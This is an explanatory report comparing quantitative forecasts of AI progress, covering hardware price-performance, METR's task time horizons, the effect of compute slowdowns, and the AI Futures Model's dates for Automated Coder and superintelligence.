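growth in price-performance = θ × H^(−0.077) × R^0.14 × (share of the possible improvement still to come)

where H is price-performance, R is annual research spending and θ is a constant that makes growth start at 27.5 per cent a year. The last term measures improvement on a logarithmic scale and falls from 1 to 0 as chips approach a ceiling 100,000 times above today's level. After a tenfold improvement in chips, growth is a third slower if research spending hasn't changed. To restore the original rate, spending would have to rise about 17-fold.

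Research spending therefore improves chips much less in *GATE* than in Davidson's model. Even an 80-fold increase in spending would not double the rate of improvement. *GATE* uses Davidson's estimate of how productive hardware research has been, but assumes that extra money buys proportionally less research. Before the ceiling has any effect, each doubling of annual spending eventually yields 1.8 doublings of price-performance, compared with five in Davidson's model.

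In *GATE*, costs also rise steeply when the planner expands the chip supply quickly, and about 30 per cent of the existing stock wears out each year. Better chips help only once someone buys them, whereas a better algorithm immediately makes every existing chip more productive.

### The dates

*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), which introduces a later model from the AI Futures Project, reports that the Full Takeoff Model with Davidson's original settings gives an AGI date of 2040. Davidson's report gives 2044 for his best-guess settings and a median of 2043 across the random draws. He estimated that letting AI compensate for less training by thinking longer would make his best-guess date about five years earlier, which probably explains most of the difference.

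Compute and algorithms have since improved faster than Davidson expected. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, newer data put the model's median in the late 2020s or early 2030s, roughly ten years earlier than 2040. Davidson estimated that including AI's help with research and its boost to the economy brought AGI forward by about six years relative to Cotra's model. Correcting the growth rates has therefore moved the forecast more than adding this feedback did.

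With *GATE*'s median settings, AGI arrives in 2034. That date depends on a level of spending that no one has actually undertaken. In *AI and explosive growth redux* (2025), Potlogea and Ho, two of the model's developers, report that its planner would have invested $25 trillion in AI in 2025. That is about 80 times *GATE*'s starting figure for total world spending on AI chips, hardware research and algorithm research. However, *GATE* also starts algorithmic progress at 70 per cent a year, well below most recent estimates. The first error makes the date too early and the second makes it too late, so they could offset each other and leave 2034 about right.

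Epoch AI's documentation for the model calls its outputs "conditional forecasts" and warns that they are not the institute's own predictions.

### A chip forecast that assumes AGI hasn't arrived

Some hardware forecasts are conditional on AI progress. Romeo Dean, who co-wrote the AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2027*, expects price-performance to grow about 1.4x a year through 2045 if there is no AGI by then. He expects computing power per unit of chip area to grow about 1.25x a year, mostly because manufacturers will keep fitting in more transistors, and chip area per dollar to grow about 1.1x a year, as manufacturing gets cheaper and Nvidia's profit margin shrinks. Multiplying the two rates gives just under 1.4x.

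The 1.4x rate applies only to futures in which AGI hasn't arrived by 2045, but somebody copying the number into another model can easily leave out that condition. Suppose that at the end of 2026 AGI needs 100 times as much computing as a developer can afford, and that only chips are improving. At 1.4x a year, the gap closes in 13.7 years, in 2040, which contradicts the condition. A 1,000-fold gap would close in 2047, which is consistent with it.

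In most futures without AGI by 2045, AI has disappointed people or turned out to be very hard to build. AI has probably helped less with chip design in these futures, and investors may have lost patience. If AGI arrives in 2035, chips could well improve faster than 1.4x a year in the years before.

AI progress could also slow hardware improvement. Dean's figure includes a one-off fourfold gain from the fall in Nvidia's margin, but during an AI boom, customers might compete so hard for chips that the margin stays high. Without that gain, his other numbers give about 1.31x a year. Because AI progress could either raise or lower the hardware rate, a forecaster can't account for it just by adding something to the rate.

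A consistent forecast needs a different hardware rate for each year. For 2030, it should use the growth expected if AGI hasn't arrived by 2030. That average includes futures in which AGI arrives in 2032 and AI is already doing much of the chip design. A rate conditional on no AGI by 2045 excludes those futures.

Even without AGI, the 1.4x annual growth in price-performance depends on funding. Another participant in the discussion where Dean gave his estimate said that if spending on AI chips levels off, research budgets may too, and price-performance might almost stop improving. With Davidson's research returns, however, price-performance would still grow by an average of about 1.19x a year over twenty years if research spending stayed flat. To average 1.4x, the world's cumulative spending on hardware research would have to nearly quadruple in that time.

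### Unmeasured parameters and the choice of structure

Models with feedback need many more inputs than a trend line. The Full Takeoff Model has 16 main parameters and about 50 others, and *GATE* has more than 40. Researchers have data on chip prices and research budgets, but nobody has measured how much compute it takes to automate a fifth of all cognitive work, or how much the remaining human tasks would slow research. In *GATE*, the limit on how much algorithms can improve ranges from 50-fold to 100-millionfold.

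The forecast depends heavily on these guesses. With Cotra's requirements, Davidson's simulation gave a 10 per cent chance of full automation before 2030 and a 10 per cent chance that it would take until 2100 or later. Lowering the median requirement to about 10³¹ FLOP moved the median date from 2043 to 2033. This shift is larger than the effect of the feedback, and it comes from the same uncertain quantity that dominated Cotra's model.

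Trying other parameter values can't reveal a mistake in the equations. Both models reduce AI ability to one number, effective compute, and assume that this number rises smoothly. Neither includes the supply of training data. *GATE* also assumes that AI can eventually do any task, given enough compute, so running it can't show whether full automation will happen.

The models differ most on what happens once AI can do most research. Davidson thinks it more likely than not that AI would then improve its own algorithms faster and faster, even without more chips. Potlogea and Ho explain that their model rules this out in practice, because algorithms could become hundreds of times more efficient within a year only if the whole economy grew by more than 1,000 per cent. The two models share much of their evidence, so this difference comes largely from how their developers wrote the equations. It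 also affects how much hardware matters. If algorithms can improve that fast on their own, AI may pass the later milestones before any better chips are made.

The amount of investment that *GATE* recommends raises doubts about the model's structure. Under its default settings, the world economy grows 23 per cent in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho call extremely unlikely. When they made investors uncertain about how much work AI could automate and let companies capture only part of the benefit of their research, initial AI investment fell from 24 to 15 per cent of world output, still far above real spending. They suspect that the world is investing too little, but accept that investors may see something the model leaves out. They could add obstacles until the results looked realistic, but they worry that this would force the model to give the answer they wanted.

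## What a compute slowdown would do to METR's task-length trend

Davidson's model and *GATE* both convert effective compute into the share of human work that AI can do, but nobody has measured that conversion. METR measures something narrower, the length of the software tasks that AI can complete, and has results for models going back to 2019. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, used those results to estimate how slower compute growth would affect AI's ability. They concluded that halving the growth rate of compute would halve the growth rate of task length.

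### How METR measures task length

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the measure. They assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person a few seconds, such as picking out a type of file by its name. One of the longer ones, speeding up a program that tests trading strategies, takes about eight hours. Skilled professionals attempted most of the tasks, and the length of a task is the average time of those who succeeded. Each AI model then tried every task about eight times, and METR fitted a curve to its successes and failures:

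P(success) = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t* ÷ *h*)^*s*)

Here *t* is the task's length, *s* is how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer, and *h* is the model's 50 per cent task time horizon, the length at which the formula gives one half. The 80 per cent task time horizon, where the formula gives 0.8, is four to six times shorter than *h*. If a model's 50 per cent horizon is an hour and its 80 per cent horizon is 12 minutes, the same curve gives it a 20 per cent chance of success on a five-hour task.

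A model with a two-hour task time horizon succeeds on average about half the time at tasks that take people two hours. The model usually finishes these tasks several times faster than people do, and its success rate varies from task to task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, which has a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

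OpenAI's GPT-2, from 2019, had a 50 per cent task time horizon of two seconds. OpenAI's o3, from April 2025, reached 110 minutes. Across the leading models over that period, the horizon doubled every 207 days, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 166 to 240 days.

Kwa and colleagues extended this trend to tasks that take a person a month, or 167 working hours, and got a date between mid-2028 and mid-2031. They noted that the date depends much more on the doubling time than on the starting level. Going from o3's 110 minutes to a month takes six and a half doublings, which at seven months each would last until about the end of 2028. That date would slip by seven months if METR had overestimated o3's ability by a factor of two, but by 3.7 years if the doubling time were twice as long.

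METR's tasks are less messy than most real work. A program scores them, they involve no other people, and a single mistake rarely ruins the result. Kwa and colleagues checked the longer tasks for 16 features that make real work messy and found an average of 3.2. Writing a good research paper would have between 9 and 15. Each extra feature lowered the success rate by about eight percentage points. AI improved about as quickly on the messier tasks as on the rest, but no task had more than eight of the features.

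The measured trend also depends on which tasks METR includes. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* expanded the collection to 228 tasks. The doubling time over the whole period stayed at 196 days, but for models released since 2024 it fell from 109 days to 89. At least part of that drop comes from the change in tasks, because the models tested were mostly the same.

### Why task length would follow compute

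Kwa and colleagues thought that limits on compute would slow the trend somewhat, but that companies would make up part of the loss by investing more in algorithms. Whitfill and colleagues argue that algorithms would slow down too. Let *Y* be the task time horizon, *C* training compute and *A* the gain from better algorithms. *E* is experiment compute, the computing power that researchers spend on trying out ideas, as opposed to final training runs. The model has two equations:

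- *Y* = F(*A* × *C*)
- yearly growth of *A* ∝ *E*^λ ÷ *A*^β

In the first equation, task length depends only on effective compute. In the second, algorithms improve faster when researchers run more experiments, but get harder to improve as they get better.

If experiment compute grows steadily, the growth of algorithms settles at a steady rate as well. The rate stays constant only when *E*^λ and *A*^β grow equally fast, so with growth rates measured in logarithms,

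growth of *A* = (λ ÷ β) × growth of *E*

At the recent pace of compute growth, this takes only months. Now let γ be the percentage by which task length rises when effective compute rises by 1 per cent. Then

growth of *Y* = γ × (growth of *C* + (λ ÷ β) × growth of *E*)

If training and experiment compute both grow at the same rate *g*, the growth rate of task length is γ × (1 + λ ÷ β) × *g*. Between 2019 and 2025, task length and compute both grew at roughly constant rates, so on this model γ must have been constant. If γ remains constant, the growth rate of task length is proportional to that of compute.

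For OpenAI, the company with the most data on both, compute and task length grew at nearly the same rate. The table assumes the rates were exactly equal.

| Growth of compute | How it might come about | Task length doubles every | Time for a tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3x a year | The 2019 to 2025 trend | 7 months | 1.9 years |
| 1.8x a year | Half that rate, in logarithms | 14 months | 3.9 years |
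| 1.4x a year | Flat budgets, chips improving 1.4x | 25 months | 6.8 years |
| 1.2x a year | Flat budgets, chips improving 1.2x | 46 months | 12.6 years |

In the last two rows, better chips are the only source of extra compute, and changing the assumed hardware rate moves the forecast by nearly six years for each tenfold increase in task length. The hardware rate mattered much less in the earlier table of effective compute because algorithms there kept improving threefold a year even with flat budgets, whereas here they slow down along with compute.

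Whitfill and colleagues make their forecast conditional on there being no software-only singularity, in which algorithms improve at a runaway pace without more chips. Davidson thinks this is likely once AI can do most research. The second equation excludes it by assumption, since it includes experiments but no human or AI researchers, so the model would stop applying if a singularity began. There is no rule for deciding whether one has begun, so two people could disagree about whether the forecast still applied.

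### A test on Llama and Qwen

If γ is constant, task length plotted against training compute on logarithmic scales should form a straight line for models that share the same algorithms. Whitfill and colleagues tested this with two families of openly available models in several sizes, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. For most of the 30 data points, they inferred task length from scores on other benchmarks. They measured Llama directly on METR's tasks, though less carefully than METR usually does.

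Whitfill and colleagues fitted lines with the same slope but different starting heights. The shared slope explained about 91 per cent of the variation left after allowing for those heights (R² = 0.906). The largest models fell somewhat below the fitted lines, possibly because Meta trained all its Llama 3.1 models on the same body of text, which left the larger ones with too little data for their size. To correct for this, the researchers replaced each model's compute with the least that could have produced the same training loss, and R² rose to 0.949. The slope, their estimate of γ, was 0.454. At that slope, ten times more training compute lets models complete tasks about 2.8 times as long if the algorithms stay the same.

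The line held over about four orders of magnitude of compute, but the researchers don't consider two families decisive. A bigger limitation is that the test covers only the first equation, which describes how ability rises with compute when algorithms stay fixed. The claim about a slowdown also assumes that algorithmic progress depends on compute. If algorithms instead kept improving at their old pace whatever happened to compute, the Llama and Qwen results would be the same, but halving the growth of compute would slow the growth of task length by about a quarter instead of a half. This is because Whitfill and colleagues take λ ÷ β to be about 0.95 at OpenAI, so training compute directly supplies 1 ÷ 1.95, or 51 per cent, of the growth in task length.

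### The one-month task in 2029 or 2033

Whitfill and colleagues based their projection on OpenAI's forecasts of its computing budget up to 2030, which The Information, a technology news site, reported in September 2025. They assumed that growth after 2030 would continue at the 2029 to 2030 rate, and that computing power per dollar would keep improving as it had since 2018. Under these assumptions, compute follows its past trend until about 2028 and then grows more slowly.

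In this projection, AI completes one-month tasks with 50 per cent success in 2033, compared with 2029 if the old trend continues. The same milestone at 80 per cent success is delayed by seven years, while one-week tasks at 50 per cent success are delayed by only two.

Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress needed to reach them comes after the slowdown. Suppose growth drops to a fraction *f* of its old rate. A milestone that was due *T* years after the drop now arrives *T* ÷ *f* years after it, so the delay is *T* × (1 ÷ *f* − 1). If *f* is one third, a milestone due one year after the drop comes two years late, and one due three years after it comes six years late. A milestone due before the drop isn't delayed.

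The same arithmetic explains the seven-year delay. The 80 per cent time horizon is about five times shorter than the 50 per cent one, so it reaches one-month tasks 2.3 doublings later, which is 16 months on the old trend. In the projection, these extra doublings add three years to the delay, which implies that task length grows at only about a third of its old rate after the slowdown.

Whitfill and colleagues tried changing two of their assumptions. They first let algorithms depend on human researchers as well as experiments:

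growth of *A* = 0.95 × (0.33 × growth of *E* + 0.67 × growth of the workforce)

OpenAI's staff had been growing 1.6x a year. If staff kept growing at that rate while compute growth halved, task-length growth would fall by about 45 per cent instead of 50. If companies also hired more slowly, as they might when investment declines, the reduction would be closer to the original 50 per cent.

This version matters more if the workforce includes AI. If compute had been growing 3.3x a year, then by the formula, a workforce growing about 5.4x a year would fully offset halving that growth rate. No company can hire people that fast, but it could perhaps add AI researchers at that rate. The proportionality claim therefore depends on AI not yet doing much of the research.

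Whitfill and colleagues also allowed for diminishing returns, because the largest models fell slightly below the straight line. A curve that bends downwards fits the data a little better, with an R² of 0.972. It lengthens the delays, from two years to seven for one-week tasks, because each doubling of task length takes more compute than the last and more of that compute has to come after the slowdown. If returns are increasing instead, the delays will be shorter than the straight line implies.

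### Why compute might grow more slowly

OpenAI's forecasts are one reason to expect a slowdown. Epoch AI gave a more general reason in *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* (2025). Larger computing projects take longer to build, and investors want to see what one expansion earns before they pay for the next.

| What a company has to do | Investment in compute | Lead time |
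|---|---|---|
| Rent chips | Under $30 million | About none |
| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | 6 months |
| Build a data centre | $3 billion | 1 to 2 years |
| Build a very large data centre and power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2 to 3 years |
| Have a new chip factory built | $300 billion | 4 to 5 years |

Each tenfold increase in the value of a company's computing equipment adds roughly a year to lead times. In 2025 OpenAI probably had over $15 billion worth of equipment, and that stock was growing 2.2x a year. At this rate it would be worth a trillion dollars in about 2030. Epoch AI estimated that lengthening lead times would delay this to about 2035. A trillion dollars is about 67 times $15 billion, so adding one year for each tenfold increase would delay it by less than two years. Epoch AI's estimate is a five-year delay because it expects the delays to accumulate.

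Growing 67-fold in ten years instead of five works out to about 1.5x a year. If chips also improved 1.4x a year, OpenAI's computing power would grow 2.1x a year instead of 3.1x. Under the equal-growth assumption in the earlier table, task length would then double about every 11 months instead of every seven. If chips improved only 1.2x a year, each doubling would take 14 months.

Companies may find ways to shorten lead times. The AI company xAI built its Colossus data centre in 122 days, though projects that size typically take one to two years. Developers can apply for permits before they have the money, and better benchmarks might let investors judge a model's value before anybody deploys it. Epoch AI concedes that lead times might grow only half as fast as it expects, but still thinks a slowdown is coming.

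A company can also hide a slowdown for a while by moving compute from experiments to training. Epoch AI thought training compute could keep growing 5x a year for another year or two this way. Whitfill and colleagues estimated that training used about a tenth of OpenAI's research compute. If the total grew 2.2x a year and training compute grew 5x, training would take up about half of the total after two years. Compute for experiments would grow only 1.6x a year, so algorithmic progress would start to slow while the published figures for training compute still showed fast growth.

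Epoch AI has also identified bottlenecks that could slow compute growth around 2030. Training compute for the most impressive language models had grown at least 10,000-fold since GPT-2, and Kwa and colleagues were unsure that the world had the capacity for many more tenfold increases within five years.

In 2022, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University warned that developers would "soon" be unable to keep increasing the compute used for deep learning, and that the slowdown might already have begun. Training was expensive, AI chips were scarce, and very large models caused congestion between processors. CSET considered it almost certain that developers could not overcome all three problems well enough to maintain the previous decade's growth in compute.

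CSET's "soon" is too vague to score, but its figures for past growth allow a comparison. One of the largest models of 2020 had used 600,000 times as much compute as a famous model from 2012, or 5.3x growth a year. Epoch AI estimates that compute for leading language models has grown 5x a year since 2020. By that measure, growth had barely slowed by late 2026, four years after the warning. The obstacles CSET described were real, but it underestimated how much companies would spend to overcome them. Epoch AI's version will be easier to check because it gives a starting value, a growth rate and a year.

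### What happened in 2026

In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues reported that the task time horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. The best public models had reached 27 hours on METR's new, harder tasks. Extending the seven-month doubling trend from o3 would have given 13 hours by then, so the models were about one doubling ahead of it.

In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who now works at METR, writes that in January she expected the longest task time horizon at the end of the year to be 24 hours. That is close to the 27 hours, but she had already given up on the forecast. By early March METR had measured Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, and her forecast seemed much too low to her. The measurement had a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks long enough to test such a model. METR later warned that results above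 16 hours were unreliable on that set of tasks. The 27 hours comes from different tasks, so it doesn't prove her January forecast right, but it does show that a single measurement could settle little.

The faster trend began before 2026. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates a 40 per cent acceleration in METR's measure to October 2024, around the time developers began to rely heavily on reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and gets rewarded for success. A doubling time of 3.6 months is about 110 days, almost the same as the 109 days measured on METR's original tasks for models released since 2024. The trend seems to have sped up once and then kept that pace, although changes in the tasks make this hard to establish.

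This weakens the proportionality claim, because the derivation started from a constant growth rate in task length. Doubling every 3.6 months means growing 10x a year, up from 3.3x, and by Epoch AI's estimate training compute has grown 5x a year throughout. Something other than training compute must have sped up. Whitfill and colleagues' first equation gives an idea of how much:

growth of *A* = (growth of *Y* ÷ γ) − growth of *C*

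On data up to 2025, this calculation gave algorithmic progress of about 3.5x a year. It gives about 32x if task length grows 10x a year and training compute grows 5x. That is far above Ho and colleagues' estimate of 6x, but within their range of 1x to 50x. It is also within the 16x to 60x range in MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), which tracks the least training compute any model has needed to reach a given capability level. The 32x estimate uses the γ from Llama and Qwen, but γ may be higher for models trained with much more reinforcement learning.

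Reinforcement learning could have sped up the trend temporarily, because it started from a small share of compute and developers could expand it much faster than their total budgets. *METR Time Horizons*, an online essay from early 2026, predicted that the pace would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of compute spending. METR's November results show no such slowdown yet. If it comes, the proportionality claim could hold again from a higher starting point.

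Under the other main explanation, the condition Whitfill and colleagues attached would not hold. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled, probably mostly because AI is doing research. If so, the workforce in the modified formula is growing much faster than 1.6x a year, and slower growth in compute would slow progress less than the original model predicts.

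The acceleration may also be confined to certain kinds of work. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found acceleration mainly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer and reinforcement learning is easy to apply. METR's November tests included some tasks that call for judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A forecast that AI will complete month-long tasks with checkable answers could therefore come true well before AI can do a month of ordinary research.

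### Anthropic's statement about compute

Kaplan credited algorithms with most of the recent gain in AI's abilities, but he also wrote on 4 December 2026 that compute remains "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Both can be true if compute matters mainly for running experiments, which is its role in Whitfill and colleagues' second equation.

Kaplan's ceiling of 10²⁶ FLOP for most of Anthropic's 2026 models undermines the simplifying assumption that training and experiment compute grow together. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) reports a clarification that the figure includes reinforcement learning, so it does not leave out the fastest-growing part of training compute. Vladimir Nesov replied in a comment that Anthropic's largest models may have used more, since the ceiling applies only to "most" models. If training and experiment compute have grown at different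 rates, a forecaster needs separate figures for experiment compute, which companies rarely publish.

backslashN was worried about international agreements that would control AI by monitoring large computing clusters. If a leading model needs less than 10²⁶ FLOP, developers outside the monitored clusters could soon train something similar. Limiting the size of training runs would then do little to slow AI. A limit on a company's total compute would do more, if Kaplan is right about research.

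The next table shows how much the forecasts depend on the link between compute and algorithms. It starts from METR's 27 hours in November 2026 and assumes that the 80 per cent task time horizon is one-fifth as long and that compute growth halved immediately.

| Assumption | Task length doubles every | One-month tasks, 50% success | One-month tasks, 80% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute growth doesn't slow | 3.6 months | September 2027 | May 2028 |
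| It halves, and algorithms are unaffected | 4.3 months | October 2027 | August 2028 |
| It halves, and algorithms slow in proportion | 7.2 months | June 2028 | November 2029 |

Even in the last row, the delays are 9 and 18 months, compared with four and seven years in Whitfill and colleagues' projection. This is partly because their slowdown is more severe, and partly because AI is much closer to the milestone than it was in 2025, so a slowdown can delay fewer doublings. Their slowdown starts around 2028, and if the current trend continues, AI will reach a 50% success rate on one-month tasks before then.

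## The AI Futures Model: forecasts with compute growth continued, stopped or cut

Whitfill and colleagues' projection holds only while AI does little of its own research. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, published a model in December 2025 that also starts from METR's task lengths, but in which AI speeds up its developers' work. The model's first milestone is Automated Coder, an AI that can replace all of a leading AI company's human programmers. In one run, Automated Coder arrives in 2030 if the company's computing power keeps growing, and in 2039 if that growth stops at the start of 2027.

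### From computing power to Automated Coder

To define the milestone, the developers imagine sending the AI back to the present and giving it 5 per cent of the company's compute. Working alone, it must be as productive as the company's human programmers would be without any AI. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* describes how the model dates this:

1. The developers project the leading company's compute and staff. Experiment compute has been growing about 3x a year and staff 2x. If nobody builds AGI first, they expect these rates to slow to about 2x and 1.5x by 2030.
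2. Compute and staff together produce research effort. From interviews and surveys, the developers estimate that ten times more experiment compute raises research effort 2.5-fold. A hundred times more programmers would only double it.
3. Research effort improves algorithms, with diminishing returns. Better algorithms and more training compute raise effective compute.
4. Automated Coder arrives when effective compute reaches the requirement.

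As effective compute grows, AI does more of the programming, which increases research effort in the second step. Experiments limit this increase to about 15-fold, however much programming AI does.

The original version takes the compute requirement from METR's measurements. Each forecaster guesses the length of task an Automated Coder would have to complete with 80 per cent success, then extends the trend in task length to find the effective compute at which AI would reach that length. The developers prefer a trend in which each doubling of task length takes less effective compute than the last. They reason that AI will eventually beat people at tasks of every length, so the task time horizon must become infinite at some point. With Daniel Kokotajlo's other settings unchanged, assuming a constant doubling time moved the forecast for Automated Coder from 2029 to 2034.

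The forecasters run the model as a Monte Carlo simulation, then adjust the result by judgement. In December 2025 Eli Lifland moved his median from late 2030 to mid-2032, mainly to allow for mistakes in the model and shortages of training data. He gave Automated Coder a 10 per cent chance of arriving by mid-2027 and the same chance of arriving in 2085 or later. Kokotajlo moved his median from 2029 to 2030.

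### Why the date was later than in *AI 2027*

The model behind *AI 2027* used a somewhat harder milestone, the Superhuman Coder. This AI is as productive as a company would be if all its programmers matched its best one, worked 30 times faster and had 30 copies of themselves. With Lifland's median settings, the old model put it in January 2027 and the new one in December 2031. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* divides the five years like this:

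| Change to the model | Delay |
|---|---|
| Smaller effect from AI helping with research | About 2 years |
| Slower growth in compute and staff | About 1 year |
| Counting experiment compute as an input to research | About 1 year |
| New estimates for other quantities, mostly the task-length trend | About 1 year |

The two-year item is largely a correction. The old model implicitly assumed that if AI doubled the pace of research, algorithms would improve twice as fast forever, even though each improvement makes the next harder to find. A programming error also made the model overstate AI's help in the years before the milestone.

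The developers don't separate compute from staff in the one-year delay, so slower compute growth accounts for at most about a year. The older forecast, Dean's *Compute Forecast* (2025), already included a slowdown. Dean expected the leading company's compute to grow 3.4x a year until the end of 2027, the product of 1.35x for better chips, 1.65x for making more of them and 1.5x for the company's rising share of the world's supply. He expected that share to reach 15 to 20 per cent. Growing 1.5x a year, a 20 per cent share would reach 100 per cent in about four years. Dean also expected growth in chip production to fall to about 1.25x a year after 2027, when AI chips would start to fill the most advanced factories.

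If the company's share stops growing and production slows as Dean expects, compute grows only 1.7x a year. Better chips then account for 57 per cent of the growth, measured in logarithms, compared with 25 per cent before. How fast chips improve therefore matters mainly for later dates, as in Cotra's model.

### If compute growth stops

A member of the project ran the model with settings that put Automated Coder in early 2030, then stopped the growth of both training and experiment compute on different dates. The last column shows the additional time until superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best people at virtually all cognitive tasks.

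| Compute growth | Automated Coder | From Automated Coder to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Continues | Early 2030 | 1.3 years |
| Stops at the start of 2029 | March 2031 | 4 years |
| Stops at the start of 2027 | 2039 | Well over 5 years |

Stopping compute growth two years earlier lengthens the delay from one year to nine, because the effect of a stop builds up gradually. The company keeps all its chips and can run as many experiments as before, so its algorithms keep improving at nearly the old pace at first and slow down only as it goes without the new chips it would have bought.

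A rough calculation gives similar dates. Growth in training compute supplies about half of AI progress, and the company loses that half at once. The other half comes from algorithms, and it slows gradually. About 70 per cent of the growth in research effort comes from experiment compute, so algorithmic progress eventually falls to 30 per cent of the pace it would have had, averaging about half that pace over the first twelve years. Overall progress therefore averages about a quarter of the pace it would have had, and the three years of progress that remained in 2027 take about twelve.

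If compute growth stops at the start of 2029, only 1.2 years of progress remain. Algorithmic progress has little time to slow down, so AI keeps advancing at about half speed and needs 2.4 years, close to the 2.2 years in the simulation. The company also has four to nine times as much experiment compute as it would have if growth had stopped in 2027.

As in Whitfill and colleagues' projection, the delay depends on how near the milestone is when growth changes. In August 2026 Kokotajlo's median for Automated Coder was November 2027. If he was right, a stop at the start of 2027 would come less than a year before the milestone and, by the half-speed rule, delay it by about ten months. The nine-year figure comes from a forecast that its author has abandoned. But even the 2029 stop triples the time between Automated Coder and superintelligence, because experiments are already scarce when that period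 begins.

### If a company loses nine-tenths of its compute

Cutting compute slows AI progress immediately. In 2026 the project estimated that if a company's research compute fell to a tenth and stayed there, its progress would slow by a factor of about six (median, with an 80 per cent range of 3.5 to 8) compared with a company whose compute had stopped growing. Progress that would take the company with constant compute a year would take the company with reduced compute about six years.

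The developers first had to change how the model counts effective compute. Multiplying all past training by today's algorithms, as most such models do, gives two bad answers. If the cut applies to past training as well, the company's best AI suddenly gets worse, although nobody has deleted it. If past training stays as it was, every new algorithm improves training runs that finished years ago, and the cut seems to do little harm. The revised model values each operation by the algorithms in use when the company performs it. Let *K* be the effective compute that has gone into the company's best AI, *T* the operations it spends on training each year, and *A* the gain from algorithms. Then

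yearly growth of *K* = *T* × *A* ÷ *K*

Cutting *T* to a tenth immediately cuts the growth rate of *K* to a tenth. The rate then partly recovers because algorithms keep improving while *K* barely rises, so each new operation adds more relative to the existing stock. Eventually *K* grows at the same rate as *A*.

The size of the lasting slowdown, *N*, follows from comparing the two companies when their AI is equally good. The reduced company has a tenth of the hardware but is growing only *N* times more slowly, so its algorithms must be 10 ÷ *N* times better. It also has fewer experiments to improve them with. If algorithms improve in proportion to (experiment compute)^λ ÷ *A*^β, as in Whitfill and colleagues' second equation, then

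*N* = 10^λ × (10 ÷ *N*)^β, which gives *N* = 10^((λ + β) ÷ (1 + β))

If ten times the compute gives 2.5 times the research effort, as estimated, λ is about 0.4. The slowdown is then fourfold if β is 0.5, fivefold if it is 1 and about sixfold if it is 2. It would be 2.5-fold if new algorithms never got harder to find, and would approach tenfold if they became almost impossible to find.

The range of 3.5 to 8 comes mostly from uncertainty about how fast algorithms are improving now. The timing of a cut matters much less than the timing of a stop in growth, and a pause and cut two years before Automated Coder still slows progress about fivefold. If anything, the estimate is too low, because it assumes the company can always continue training its existing AI, while a new design might force it to start again with a tenth of the hardware.

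### Grading *AI 2027*

The scenario's dozens of predictions about 2025 and 2026 gave the project another way to set a date. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared each measured change with the change they had predicted. A pace of 1 means that progress was as fast as the scenario predicted. They estimated an overall pace of about 0.65 in February, and a preliminary update in July raised the estimate to about 0.75.

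The results behind the average were very uneven. In the scenario, the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing faults in real software, rose from 72 to 85 per cent by mid-2025, but the actual best score was only 74.5 per cent. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. Compute growth was mostly on schedule, though Lifland and Kokotajlo doubted that the largest single training run had grown much since February 2025. Task length grew on schedule compared with a typical run of the original model, but at only two-thirds of the pace in the graph they had published, which contained an error.

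The speed-up that AI gives to research was well behind the scenario's forecast, partly because the project lowered its estimate of the initial speed-up after publication. As a result, its estimate for the end of 2025 was about the same as its original estimate for the start of the scenario.

At 65 per cent of the scenario's pace, the transition from full coding automation to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected training compute and staff to grow more slowly than before, and accounting for this delayed the start of the transition by about half a year, to mid-2028, and its end by a year, to mid-2030.

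### The updates of April and August 2026

| Median for Automated Coder | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Brendan Halstead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 | None published |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | None published |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 | January 2029 |

In April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) explained in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that AI programming ability had improved faster than they expected. METR had changed its set of tasks, and new models had continued the fast trend since 2024. Kokotajlo lowered his median estimate of the doubling time of task length from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland lowered his from 5.5 to 4.5. Kokotajlo was also so impressed by Claude Opus 4.6 that he lowered his estimate of the task length required for an Automated Coder from three years to one.

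A simple extrapolation shows how much each of these changes matters. It starts from April 2026, when AI could complete 1.5-hour tasks with 80 per cent success, and counts a year as 2,000 working hours. In the last column, the first doubling of task length takes four months and each later doubling takes 10 per cent less time than the one before.

| Task length required | Doubling every 5.5 months | Every 4 months | 4 months, then ever quicker |
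|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | October 2031 | April 2030 | September 2028 |
| 1 year | January 2031 | October 2029 | July 2028 |

In every column, the doubling time affects the forecast more than the task length an Automated Coder needs. In the last column, task length becomes infinite after 40 months, so a threefold change in the required length makes little difference. A forecaster using that column doesn't need to know the required length precisely, but does need to know how quickly the doublings shorten, and METR's data give little guidance on that.

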